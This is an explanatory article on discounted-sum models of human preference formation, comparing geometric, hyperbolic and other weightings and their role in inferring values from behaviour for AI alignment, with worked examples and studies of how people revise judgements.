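# Discounted-sum models of how human preferences form, and their use in inferring values from behaviour

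## What the model says

A discounted-sum model of preference formation describes mathematically how a person's preferences change over time. It adds up one term for each time step, giving less weight to terms further from the present. The weight is multiplied at each step by a constant between 0 and 1, called the patience parameter and written δ (delta). At δ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Economists use such sums to describe how people weigh the present against the future, and computer scientists use them to build systems that learn from reward. AI safety researchers also use them to infer what people care about from what they do.

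Suppose a woman joins a hunting club and approves of hunting for ten months, then changes her mind and disapproves of it for the rest of her life. Someone who knew her only during those ten months would say she values hunting, and her grandchildren would say the opposite, though neither would have a fact about her wrong. A discounted sum gives a single number, but that number depends on the discount parameter δ, and a modest change in δ can reverse the answer to whether she values hunting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) is about the problem that changes of mind like hers also pose for people who train AI systems on human feedback.

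### Judgements, preferences, values and rewards

A judgement is a number for how good or bad a person considers an option at one moment. The hunter's judgement of hunting is +1 in each of the first ten months and −1 in every month after that. A preference is the ranking, or the strength of liking, that guides her choice at a given time. Her values are what she cares about, as distinct from what any one choice shows, and an observer hopes to infer them from her behaviour.

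Preferences and values can differ greatly. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that the standard notion of preference cannot define values because it treats the person as a black box, linking situations to decisions without showing the reasons. In one illustration, a test for young children called Less Is More, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, so an observer who took the pointing at face value would conclude that they want fewer treats. Sotala also argued that a black box contains no account of how values change, so it offers no way to work out how they might change next.

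Reward is how good a state or experience is in itself, apart from whatever it leads to. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. She finds nothing rewarding in being vaccinated, but she wants the shot because she expects it to prevent the flu. An observer who concludes that she likes vaccination has misread her and missed the more useful fact that she wants to stay well.

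That observer may be a computer program. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the reward a person pursues from their actions, given an assumed rule that links reward to action. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, proposed a general framework for estimating a human's values from behaviour, arguing that those values are far too complex to write down by hand. Much of the difficulty lies in the assumed rule. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that IRL assumes the person is approximately optimal, which poorly describes someone who is still learning how to act.

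Boltzmann choice is a looser rule, under which a person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its worth times a parameter beta (β), which sets how reliably she picks the better options. If two options are worth 1 and 0, she picks each half the time at β = 0, the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1, and the better one more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

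No single paper appears to have introduced the discounted-sum model of preference formation. Its parts come from different literatures, and people who write "δ" may be adding up past experiences, future rewards, or a person's successive judgements.

### Adding up past experiences

In the past-experience sum, today's preference is a weighted average of everything the person has experienced so far, and recent experiences count most:

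Pₜ = (1 − δ) · (xₜ + δxₜ₋₁ + δ²xₜ₋₂ + …) = (1 − δ) Σ δᵏxₜ₋ₖ

Pₜ is the preference at step t, xₜ is how good the experience at step t was, and k counts steps back into the past. The weights 1, δ, δ², … add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the factor (1 − δ) makes them add up to 1 and keeps the preference on the same scale as the experiences.

There is a shorter way to write this. Everything after the newest experience is just δ times the previous step's sum, so

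Pₜ = δPₜ₋₁ + (1 − δ)xₜ

At each step, the new preference is a weighted average of the old preference, with weight δ, and the value of the latest experience, with weight 1 − δ. A high δ here means that preferences change slowly. For example, if someone with δ = 0.9 and a preference of 0.5 has an experience worth −1, her preference falls to 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. She does not need to remember her whole history, because the old preference already summarises it.

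The closest published model comes from research on recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or song. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after repeated contact. In their model, a user's preference moves a fixed fraction γ of the distance towards each item the system shows. With δ = 1 − γ, this is the update rule above, apart from a shift of one step in the numbering. Their simulations used γ = 0.1, or δ = 0.9, and when the simulated system kept showing one item, the user's preference converged on that item.

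The one real difference is that Curmei and colleagues average the content itself, so users drift towards it however badly they rate it, whereas xₜ above records how good the experience was. In a separate model of surprise, they average past ratings with geometric weights to represent the level of enjoyment a user has come to expect. They did not fit either model to real users, and they say that both need such a test before anyone relies on them.

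How slow is slow? Suppose experiences have been worth *a* for a long time, then switch to *b* and stay there. After n steps the preference still has a fraction δⁿ of the distance to cover. Half of the change has passed into the preference when δⁿ = ½, which gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln δ

The weight of a past experience halves after 6.6 steps at δ = 0.9 and after 69 steps at δ = 0.99, so a small difference in δ can describe very different people. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses the same formula to set how long a system that shares out resources should keep track of who got what.

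A second measure of slowness is the mean lag, which is the average age of the experiences behind today's preference. An experience k steps old has weight (1 − δ)δᵏ, and the average of k under those weights is δ/(1 − δ), or 9 steps at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The mean lag is longer than the half-life because very old experiences raise the average even though they have little weight. If a person's experiences improve by the same amount each step, her preference eventually trails behind them by exactly the mean lag.

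Both figures are measured in steps, so a δ can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step is. A δ of 0.9 per month is equivalent to about 0.9965 per day.

Suppose the hunter starts out neutral, and each month's hunting feels as good or bad to her as she judges it to be. At δ = 0.9, her preference climbs to 0.65 over the ten good months and drops below zero only in the fifth bad one. So for four months, an observer who infers her preference from her choices will find that she likes hunting, even though she no longer approves of it. A higher δ makes preferences slower to form and slower to fade. At δ = 0.99, her preference never gets above 0.10, but it still takes ten bad months to turn negative.

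Sotala offered a similar definition of values, in words and without a discount formula. In this definition, human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards before, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. Sotala says some of these values survive even when the original source of reward disappears. In the past-experience sum, however, a preference fades if every new experience is zero. At δ = 0.9, only about 35% of it is left after ten steps and about 12% after twenty. Explaining why a man still loves the sea decades after leaving the coast would require either a δ extremely close to 1 or a different model.

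### Adding up future rewards

The future-consequence sum runs the other way in time. An option's worth now is the weighted sum of the rewards that the person expects to follow it:

Q = E[rₜ + δrₜ₊₁ + δ²rₜ₊₂ + …] = Σ δᵏE[rₜ₊ₖ]

Here rₜ₊ₖ is the reward k steps from now, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Writers usually omit the factor (1 − δ), which would rescale every option equally without changing their order. A high δ puts more weight on later rewards, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by patience.

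Suppose, with invented numbers, that Miriam's flu shot lowers her reward by 1 unit today, through lost time and a sore arm, and adds an expected 0.2 units in each of the next ten weeks by lowering her chance of illness. At δ = 0.9, the later benefits are worth 1.17 now, so Q is +0.17 and she goes to the clinic. At δ = 0.8, they are worth 0.71, so Q is −0.29 and she stays at home. Her rewards are the same in both cases. An observer who sees her stay at home and assumes δ = 0.9 will wrongly conclude that she minds the shot more or fears the flu less than she does.

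Most work on inferring values from behaviour assumes this sum. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explicitly assumes that a person's behaviour approximately maximises a sum of rewards over time, and then looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the discount as a free parameter, which a researcher must either assume or fit along with the reward. It also notes that an endless series of rewards could add up to infinity unless the parameter is kept below 1. The geometric form is also an assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, observe that earlier theory on what IRL can recover applied only to agents with geometric weights, although behavioural research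 suggests that people discount differently.

de Font-Reaulx makes a sharper complaint about IRL, namely that what it recovers is strictly a person's preferences and not the reward function that helped to produce them. In the terms used above, the observer gets Q and mistakes it for r. The complaint bites hardest when the observer has no picture of what leads to what. An observer who knows that vaccination lowers the risk of flu can explain Miriam's visit by the reward of staying well, with no reward for the shot itself. But her visit fits the other explanation too, and a single trip to the clinic will not separate them.

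*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a discounted-sum model to language models rather than people. It uses the models' choices to estimate both δ and how much each model likes different states. The reward at each step is the change in that liking from one state to the next. At δ = 0 only the immediate change counts, while at δ = 1 the changes add up to the difference in liking between the starting state and the end state. The fitted δ therefore measures how much a model's choices depend on where a path ends rather than on the next move.

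### Adding up successive judgements

Neither of these sums answers the question about the hunter directly. The past-experience sum gives her preference in a particular month. The future-consequence sum gives the worth of an option to her, once somebody has said which rewards matter. The judgement sum takes what she values to be a weighted average of her own successive judgements, now and later:

V = (1 − δ) · (J₀ + δJ₁ + δ²J₂ + …) = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗJₜ

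Jₜ is her judgement at step t, counted from the present. A high δ means weight on later judgements.

Her judgements are +1 at steps 0 to 9 and −1 from step 10 onwards. The weights on the approving months add up to 1 − δ¹⁰, and the weights on all the disapproving months add up to δ¹⁰. Subtract one from the other and the result is

V = 1 − 2δ¹⁰

| δ (per month) | Half-life, months | Mean lag, months | V |
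|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 4 | +0.79 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 9 | +0.30 |
| 0.933 | 10 | 14 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 19 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | −0.81 |

These figures follow from the formula, not from any study. The sum changes sign at about δ = 0.933, where the half-life is ten months, the same length of time as her approval lasted. The sign depends on which judgement has more than half of the total weight, and the weights before and after the half-life are equal. If her approval had lasted n months, the sum would be 1 − 2δⁿ, so at δ = 0.99 she would have had to approve of hunting for 69 months before the sum came out in its favour. The result therefore depends on patience relative to the time that revision takes, so the choice of δ is uninformative without evidence on how fast people revise their judgements, and vice versa.

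The sum also depends on the date from which it is calculated. With δ = 0.9, V is +0.30 on the day she joins. Four months later, only six months of approval remain and V is −0.06. The sign has changed even though she has learned nothing in between, still approves of hunting and is heading for the same change of mind. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants a fixed answer to what a person values. It matters less if the purpose is to advise her on what to do next.

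An observer can't know the later judgements, so has to use expected ones instead. Suppose the observer thinks there is a probability p that she will turn against hunting after ten months, and that otherwise she will always approve of it. Then V = 1 − 2pδ¹⁰. At δ = 0.99 the sum is negative only if p is above about 0.55, so even a very patient observer needs to think the change of mind more likely than not before overriding what she says today.

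At δ = 0 only her present judgement counts, and V is +1. As δ approaches 1, the ten months' share of the total weight approaches zero, and V approaches −1, her settled judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) summarises a more general idea from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He separates local utilities, which encode what a person values at one time, from global utilities, which give some weight to the local utilities of other times and which ought to guide decisions. The judgement sum is the special case in which those weights start at the present and fall geometrically into the future. It takes no account of how a change of mind came about, so it treats a view she reached by reflection the same as one somebody talked her into. That difference is central for Kanwal and Tran in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They want to regulate how AI systems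 influence people's preferences, so that the way a person's values develop stays coherent, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation.

The judgement sum adds up a person's judgements and the future-consequence sum adds up his rewards, but they are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is nearly the same. If the hunter had *enjoyed* ten months and then been miserable for ever, Q would be (1 − 2δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ), which changes sign at the same δ. The two sums can still disagree. For example, a smoker may go on enjoying cigarettes for years after coming to disapprove of smoking. His rewards then stay positive while his judgements are negative, so the sums have opposite signs at any δ high enough for the later years to outweigh the earlier ones.

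### One person, several deltas

The three deltas need not be equal. A person can be slow to change her tastes (high δ in the past-experience sum) and also unwilling to wait for a benefit (low δ in the future-consequence sum). The δ in the judgement sum need not describe her psychology, since it may express somebody's view about how much her later judgements ought to count. If a researcher fits δ = 0.9 to a man's savings decisions, that figure measures how he trades money now against money later. It is not evidence about how quickly he gets used to a new diet, or about whether his opinion at sixty should outweigh his opinion at thirty.

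The published formula that comes closest to keeping these things apart concerns humanity as a whole. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful institutions and AI systems to act in line with the "will of humanity", which they define as the set of every human's final, deliberate judgements of preference across all possible futures. In an appendix they give this value for taking action a in state x at time t:

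V(aₜ, xₜ) = Σ β^(τ−t) E[φ](τ, aₜ, xₜ), summed over all times τ from t onwards

The symbol φ measures how well the state of the world at time τ matches that human will. The "impatience factor" β is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β in Boltzmann choice. Its name is misleading because a higher β means less discounting of the future, so it is really a patience parameter. The formula is a future-consequence sum in which agreement between the world and the human will replaces reward.

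Konya and colleagues then raise the hunter's problem on a larger scale by asking whether the value of a state should depend only on humanity's present will, or also on its past and future will. They leave the question open by adding two more discounts to their fuller formula, α for expressions of will further in the past and γ for those further in the future. With all three discounts set to zero, only the present will and the present moment count. The part with γ is a judgement sum without the factor (1 − δ) in front. The part with α has no counterpart in the judgement sum, which starts at the present and leaves out the person's past judgements. It also differs from a past-experience sum, because it counts past judgements directly towards the state's value and makes no claim about how anyone's present judgement formed.

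One can apply this fuller formula to the hunter, using her judgements in place of humanity's will, to score hunting in the first month of her disapproval. Her present judgement contributes −1. With α = 0.9, her ten approving months contribute +5.86, and with γ = 0.9, all the disapproving months still to come contribute −9, for a total of −4.14. If γ is 0.5 instead, the future months contribute only −1 and the total is +3.86, which favours hunting even though she already disapproves of it and always will.

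## Why the weights shrink geometrically, and what else they could do

All the sums so far use geometric weights, which shrink by the same factor at each step. Economists call this exponential discounting. Distant things can also get less weight without a constant factor, as with weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, or weights that drop sharply once and then hardly at all. Some reasons for using a constant factor are practical and others concern rationality, and a reason that applies to one of the three sums may be irrelevant to another.

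### One number to store and one to choose

With geometric weights, a person can update her preference using only the old preference and the newest experience. No other weights allow this under a fixed linear rule. If the new preference is always *a* times the old one plus *b* times the latest experience, then repeated updates give her experiences, from newest to oldest, the geometric weights b, ab, a²b and so on. With weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, she would have to remember every experience separately, because each loses a different fraction of its weight at the next step.

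The future-consequence sum has a similar shortcut, called the Bellman equation. An option's worth is the reward now plus δ times the worth of the situation it leads to. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that this equation fails for other weights, so the standard planning methods stop working. This gives programmers a good reason to use geometric weights, but it is only weak evidence that people use them.

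Having a single parameter makes the model easy to fit. It also makes people easy to compare when they choose between one earlier and one later reward, because a higher δ always means more willingness to wait. Comparisons are harder for longer streams of rewards. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, calls one person more patient than another if delays always reduce a stream's worth to her by a smaller proportion. By that definition, two people with different δs can't be ranked when the streams are endless. For example, suppose Alice has δ = 0.9, Bob has δ = 0.5, and each expects 100 units now and 10 units three steps later. Delaying the 10 units by one more step reduces the stream's worth by 0.68% for Alice and only 0.62% for Bob, because he had already discounted most of that reward.

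Geometric weights also add up to a finite total, so an endless sum has a definite value. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic weights, which take the form 1/(1 + kd) for something d steps away, where a higher k means less patience. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that these weights have no finite total. In the judgement sum, any temporary opinion would therefore have no effect. At k = 1, the hunter's ten months of approval would have a total weight of 2.93, while the disapproval that follows would have infinite weight. Many other weights do have a finite total, including the squares of the hyperbolic ones. Squaring the weights at k = 1 gives 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on. When these are rescaled to add up to 1, the ten months get 94% of the weight and V is +0.88.

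### Plans that survive a second look

Suppose a man can choose between 10 units of reward at one step and 15 units one step later, and he gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + d). If the 10 units are available now, he takes them, since the 15 units are worth only 7.5 to him. If the rewards are instead due at steps 10 and 11, then at step 0 the smaller is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the larger is worth 15/12, or 1.25, so he plans to wait. At step 9 they are worth 5 each. At step 10 he takes the 10 units after all, although the rewards have not changed.

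With geometric weights, his preference never reverses in this way. The larger reward is always worth 1.5δ times as much as the smaller one, however far away the pair is, so on every date he chooses to wait if δ is above ⅔ and not to wait otherwise.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who reconsiders a plan will stick to it, assuming that events turn out as expected. If the weights depend only on distance from the present, he will stick to it only if they are geometric. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether he judges it in 1956 or in 1957. But Strotz called this a special case, and wrote that anyone who thinks it realistic needs to explain why people would discount that way. Someone with other weights can bind himself in advance, or he can allow for his future disobedience when he makes the plan.

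The assumption about distance matters because weights can also depend on the calendar. In Strotz's example, champagne on a birthday may matter more because of the date itself. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent whose weights change with age is still consistent as long as its later weights are proportional to its original ones. Equal weights up to a fixed date meet this condition, but equal weights on only the next two steps do not. Suppose an agent with those two-step weights can collect a reward of ½ now, ⅔ after one step, ¾ after two, and so on. There is always a better reward one step away, so it puts off collecting for ever and gets nothing. An agent with δ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the ¾.

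Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from conditions on how a person ranks endless programmes of consumption, and showed that a few simple ones imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The most important condition here is stationarity. It requires that if two programmes begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which programme the person prefers. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected the original analysis, which had unintentionally ruled out unbounded utility. They proved that geometric weights follow from stationarity, some technical conditions, and the requirement that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on later ones.

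A person can violate stationarity without seeming irrational. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* gives the example of someone who prefers the dinner menu fish, vegetables, fish over vegetables, fish, vegetables. If a fish dinner is added to the start of both menus, she may switch to the second, because she never wants fish twice in a row.

These arguments don't support geometric weights in the past-experience sum, which involves no plans. In the judgement sum, geometric weights keep the relative importance of any two future judgements the same as time passes, but V can still change. The hunter's V fell from +0.30 to −0.06 in four months because four months of approval had dropped out of the sum.

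### Stopping at a random time

The judgement sum has another interpretation, which follows directly from its formula. Imagine a process that starts at the hunter's present judgement. At each step it stops with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise it moves on to her next judgement. To stop at step t, it has to continue t times and then stop, which has probability (1 − δ)δᵗ. Those are the weights in the judgement sum, so

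V = Σ (1 − δ)δᵗJₜ = E[J_T]

where T is the random stopping time. V is therefore her expected judgement when the process stops. At δ = 0.9 there is a 65% chance that it stops during the ten months of approval and a 35% chance that it stops later, which gives +0.30 as before. The average stopping time is nine months, the same as the mean lag.

Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar justification for discounting rewards, in which an agent has a probability of 1 − δ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Human death rates are far too low for this to explain human impatience. If δ were 0.9 per month, only 28% of people would survive a year. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report in *Why wait?* that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in people and animals. Other risks, such as the chance that a promised reward never arrives,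 could explain part of the difference.

Geometric weights also require the risk to be constant and known. Suppose a reward's chance of surviving each step is either 0.9 or 0.5, and both are equally likely. The average weight falls by 30% at the first step but by about 10% at the tenth, because a reward that has survived that long is almost certainly the safer kind. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over a wide spread of possible risks can produce exactly hyperbolic weights, and that the weights become geometric again as the spread shrinks to zero. A person who discounts hyperbolically may therefore be responding sensibly to not knowing how risky it is to wait.

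### Learning from errors

The past-experience sum gets its best support from learning psychology. Its update rule can take the form

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + (1 − δ)(xₜ − Pₜ₋₁)

The last bracket is the error, which is how much better or worse the experience was than the old preference implied. The update is the same as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals learn to expect an outcome, such as food, after a signal, such as a bell. That rule changes the expectation by a learning rate times the error, so the learning rate here is 1 − δ. In the earlier example, where an experience worth −1 lowered a preference from 0.5 to 0.35, the error is −1.5 and the learning rate is 0.1.

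The match is algebraic and holds with only one signal. With several signals at once, the Rescorla–Wagner rule calculates the error from their combined prediction, so an animal learns little about a light if a bell already predicts the food. The past-experience sum has no equivalent to this. The rule also describes expectations, so using it for preferences means assuming that people like things to the extent that they expect them to be good.

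A constant learning rate is a strong assumption too. It implies that an unusually bad cup puts a woman off coffee as much after a thousand cups as after two, if she liked coffee equally beforehand.

### Equal weights, or only the latest

An equal-weight average behaves more sensibly in the coffee example. Its learning rate is 1/n at the nth experience, so each new cup matters less than the one before. But eventually the average almost stops changing. After 100 experiences worth +1, it takes another 100 worth −1 to bring it down to zero, whereas at δ = 0.9 seven are enough to take the preference below zero. Equal weights therefore suit someone whose experiences vary around a fixed level, but work badly in a changing world. In the judgement sum they also need an end date. If the hunter has 600 months to live, V is −0.97, but an observer rarely knows in advance how long the hunter will live.

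At the other extreme, δ = 0 counts only the latest experience or the present judgement. This is right if each new judgement corrects the one before, as when a man learns that his favourite mushroom is poisonous, but wrong if judgements vary with mood. If ratings of experiences contain independent random errors, averaging them at δ = 0.9 reduces the error variance to about 5% of that in a single rating, but the average responds slowly to real changes.

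### A special present

Quasi-hyperbolic weights apply a one-off discount to every reward that isn't immediate. *Four days later in Cincinnati* gives the usual formula, in which a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ. Here β is the one-off discount, unrelated to the β in Boltzmann choice, and δ shrinks the weights further with each step of delay. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and so on. The man choosing between 10 and 15 units would again take the 10 now but plan to wait for the 15 if both were far off.

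In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) derived quasi-hyperbolic weights from caring about the future more thoroughly than the standard model allows, whereas most people would attribute such weights to weak self-control. In their model, a person cares today about her overall well-being on every later day, and her well-being on each of those days already takes account of the days after it. A holiday two days away therefore counts twice, once through her well-being on the day and once through her well-being tomorrow, while a treat tomorrow counts only once. This slows the decline in the weights after the first step, and if the weights on well-being have a certain simple form, the result is exactly quasi-hyperbolic. They conclude that anyone who is fully forward-looking in this sense must be inconsistent over time.

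### Two drives

A person may also discount different things at different speeds. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes someone with a long-term reward R_l and a short-term reward R_s, each with its own patience parameter. At time t she maximises

Σ [δ_lᵏR_l(t + k) + δ_sᵏR_s(t + k)]

where δ_s is smaller than δ_l. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late party offers 10 units of short-term reward with δ_s = 0.5 per day, and an early night offers 6 units of long-term reward with δ_l = 0.99. Five days ahead, the party is worth 0.31 and the early night 5.71, so she plans to stay in. On the evening itself she compares 10 with 6 and goes out. Hyperbolic weights can't explain this change of mind, because both rewards arrive on the same day and would always have the same weight.

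Armstrong considers three ways to make her consistent and finds none of them ideal:

- **Freeze the weights she has today.** Ten days later, short-term rewards have about a thousandth of the weight of long-term ones, so this amounts to giving up parties altogether.
- **Use the same δ for both rewards.** The party now beats the early night in her long-term plans as well, which is not what she wanted either.
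- **Start from the life she actually leads.** Someone designs a new, consistent reward that keeps roughly the same mixture of parties and early nights, or slightly fewer parties if she regards them as an indulgence.

The last option fits how people often describe themselves, but somebody has to decide which of her habits belong in the description.

### Is exponential discounting the rational standard?

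Economists often treat geometric weights as the rational ones and everything else as a mistake. Callender sets out the best argument for this view that he can find, and then rejects it. The argument uses three conditions, and any two of them imply the third:

- **Stationarity:** on a given date, moving two rewards later by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers.
- **Consistency:** her preference between two dated rewards doesn't change as the dates approach.
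- **Invariance:** her preferences don't depend on the calendar date, so a choice between now and next week gets the same answer this year as next year.

If rationality requires consistency and invariance, it requires stationarity too, and with the usual technical conditions the weights must be geometric.

Most experiments can't show whether people change their minds, because they ask about near and distant rewards on a single day. Many people choose $100 now over $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week over $100 in a year. Those choices violate stationarity, even though nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether people do, researchers have to ask them again later. Callender reports that in one such study, in rural Nigeria, 43.4% of participants violated consistency and even more violated invariance. Some of those who changed their minds had a good reason, because they had unexpectedly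 lost income.

Callender doubts that rationality requires either consistency or invariance. The usual argument for consistency is that a trader could exploit someone whose preferences reverse, which would require the trader to know when that person will change her mind and at what price. Callender also asks why people should stay loyal to their earlier preferences. Someone who buys a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago seems odd, not rational. Invariance is doubtful because people's reasons change as they age. A woman of eighty has good reason to care less than a woman of thirty about how long a new roof will last.

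Strotz's result concerns someone whose desires turn out as expected, whereas the judgement sum exists because people's judgements change. Geometric weights prevent the inconsistency that comes from the passage of time alone, but not the inconsistency that comes from changing one's mind.

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, argue that what looks like impatience may not be a preference about time at all. They model someone who is perfectly patient but can't see the future clearly. She imagines how good a future reward will be, with random errors whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. Knowing this, she adjusts her estimate towards the value such rewards usually have. If that usual value is zero, her average estimate of a reward t steps away is its true value multiplied by

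D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the error at one step divided by the variance of the true values. With α = 1, these are the weights from the reversal example. She will plan to wait for the 15 units and later take the 10, much like the man in that example, but she has no wish to bind herself in advance. Her problem is poor foresight, not weak self-control.

The account predicts that people will seem more patient when they have more experience with a choice or more time to think about it. Gabaix and Laibson also cite experiments on monkeys, which seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in an equivalent foraging task. A fixed preference about time would not explain that difference. If Gabaix and Laibson are right, a low δ fitted to someone's choices may measure how well she can picture the future rather than how much she values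 it.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questions whether any fixed discount is general enough. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the low, middle or high path has a utility of 100, 0 or 50, respectively. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps, and none of the choices looks irrational. But if each state is one of the three paths, no fixed discount fits all the utilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes give two of the endless walks utilities of −30 and −20, which ranks those two walks in the wrong order.

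The difficulty arises because, under a fixed discount, the utility lost by delaying a jump by one step determines the reward for one step on that path, which determines the value of staying there for ever. A person might reasonably judge the delay and the permanent stay separately. Starting from seven axioms of rational choice, Pitis derives a discount that can vary with the agent's state and action, and can even exceed 1, provided that rewards are still discounted over the long run. A fixed discount can still reproduce the value of the best course of action, but it may give the wrong values for others. The utilities in the cliff example are invented, so they show that such preferences are possible but not that they are common.

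### When the wrong weights work better

Even if people discount hyperbolically, geometric weights may be the better practical choice. Moore and colleagues tested this with a simulated AI assistant that nudges people towards a goal, like an app that reminds patients to do their physiotherapy. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with k between 0.1 and 5. Each moved through a small world of 8 to 20 states containing a goal worth 1 and a distraction worth between 0.1 and 0.5. A nudge made the person temporarily more patient. The assistant scored +1 when the person reached the goal, −1 when they reached the distraction, and −0.1 for each nudge.

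One version of the assistant used an approximation of the true hyperbolic weights. Another used geometric weights with δ = 1/(1 + k). These match the hyperbola one step ahead and fall below it after that, so the assistant underestimates people's patience and rarely misses someone who needs help. Over 5,000 trials, in which the assistant had to learn how each world worked as it went, the geometric version earned more reward. The hyperbolic version predicted the values people placed on their options more accurately, but it more often failed to nudge when it needed to, and it took far more computing time.

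When the researchers gave the hyperbolic version an accurate model of each world, it did as well as an assistant with perfect information. Its weakness was therefore sensitivity to errors in what it had learned, not the hyperbola itself. The geometric version also had an advantage in the comparison because it assumed that each nudge would make a person completely patient, whereas the hyperbolic version used the true effect. Assuming a large effect encourages nudging, and the scoring penalised a missed nudge much more than an unnecessary one. Moore and colleagues also left out preference reversals, the behaviour that hyperbolic weights are best known for explaining. Their result is a good reason to use geometric weights when deciding whether to help someone, but it doesn't show that those weights describe what the person values.

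### Which weights suit which case

| Weights | What they assume | Where they fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | A constant chance of stopping, or a constant learning rate | Gradual changes in taste, and planning by computer |
| Hyperbolic | An unknown risk of losing the reward, or foresight that worsens with distance | Predicting choices that reverse as a reward gets closer |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | The present is special, and later steps differ only by a constant factor | Choices between now and later, such as whether to start saving |
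| Equal | No trend over time and, for future judgements, a known end date | Stable tastes with noisy experiences |
| Latest only | Each judgement fully replaces the one before | Corrections based on new facts |
| Two decay rates | Different rewards lose weight at different speeds | Temptations that a person plans to resist |

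## How fast people revise their judgements, and how to set delta

With a constant δ, a preference in the past-experience sum covers the same fraction of the remaining distance at every step, so it moves gradually and never jumps. A researcher who uses one δ for everybody also assumes that people revise their views on coffee, God and kidney transplants at the same speed, and that the young do so no faster than the old. The judgement sum requires none of these assumptions, because it can add up any series of judgements, including the hunter's abrupt reversal. But researchers still need evidence on how fast people change their minds to choose its δ.

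That evidence covers periods from minutes to decades. The main difficulty throughout is that people often answer the same question differently without having changed their minds.

### Over minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues wanted to use people's snap judgements, which are much easier to collect, to predict what they conclude after careful thought. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, such as "A blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". They had 15 seconds for a first answer, then another minute to change it, then another three minutes. A second task used politicians' claims, with longer time limits and access to a search engine. The researchers collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on the first task and 7,974 from 594 people on the second.

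Many people began at 50% and became more certain as they thought, while those who were confident at the start were less likely to move. That is compatible with a constant rate of revision, because someone who starts near her final answer does not have far to move. The slow judgements were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and they could not reliably tell differences between people from noise. One of their best prediction methods did not take into account who was answering. They judged the data unlikely to be a good testing ground. The questions were also about facts, so the answers are weak evidence about how people revise their values.

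### Over days

*Moral Change or Noise?* followed people for longer and asked them to make a moral choice about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants knew eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life that a transplant would add. They made 60 of these choices per session, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart on average. People who completed all five took a little over eight days. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

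Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients sometimes swapped between sides, so that people would not recognise the repeats. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who weighed more facts were less consistent, and those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent.

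These figures could arise even if nobody changed their mind. Someone who randomly departs from her usual answer 10% of the time will give two different answers to 18% of repeated questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The study's measure also combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so it doesn't show how much of the instability developed between sessions.

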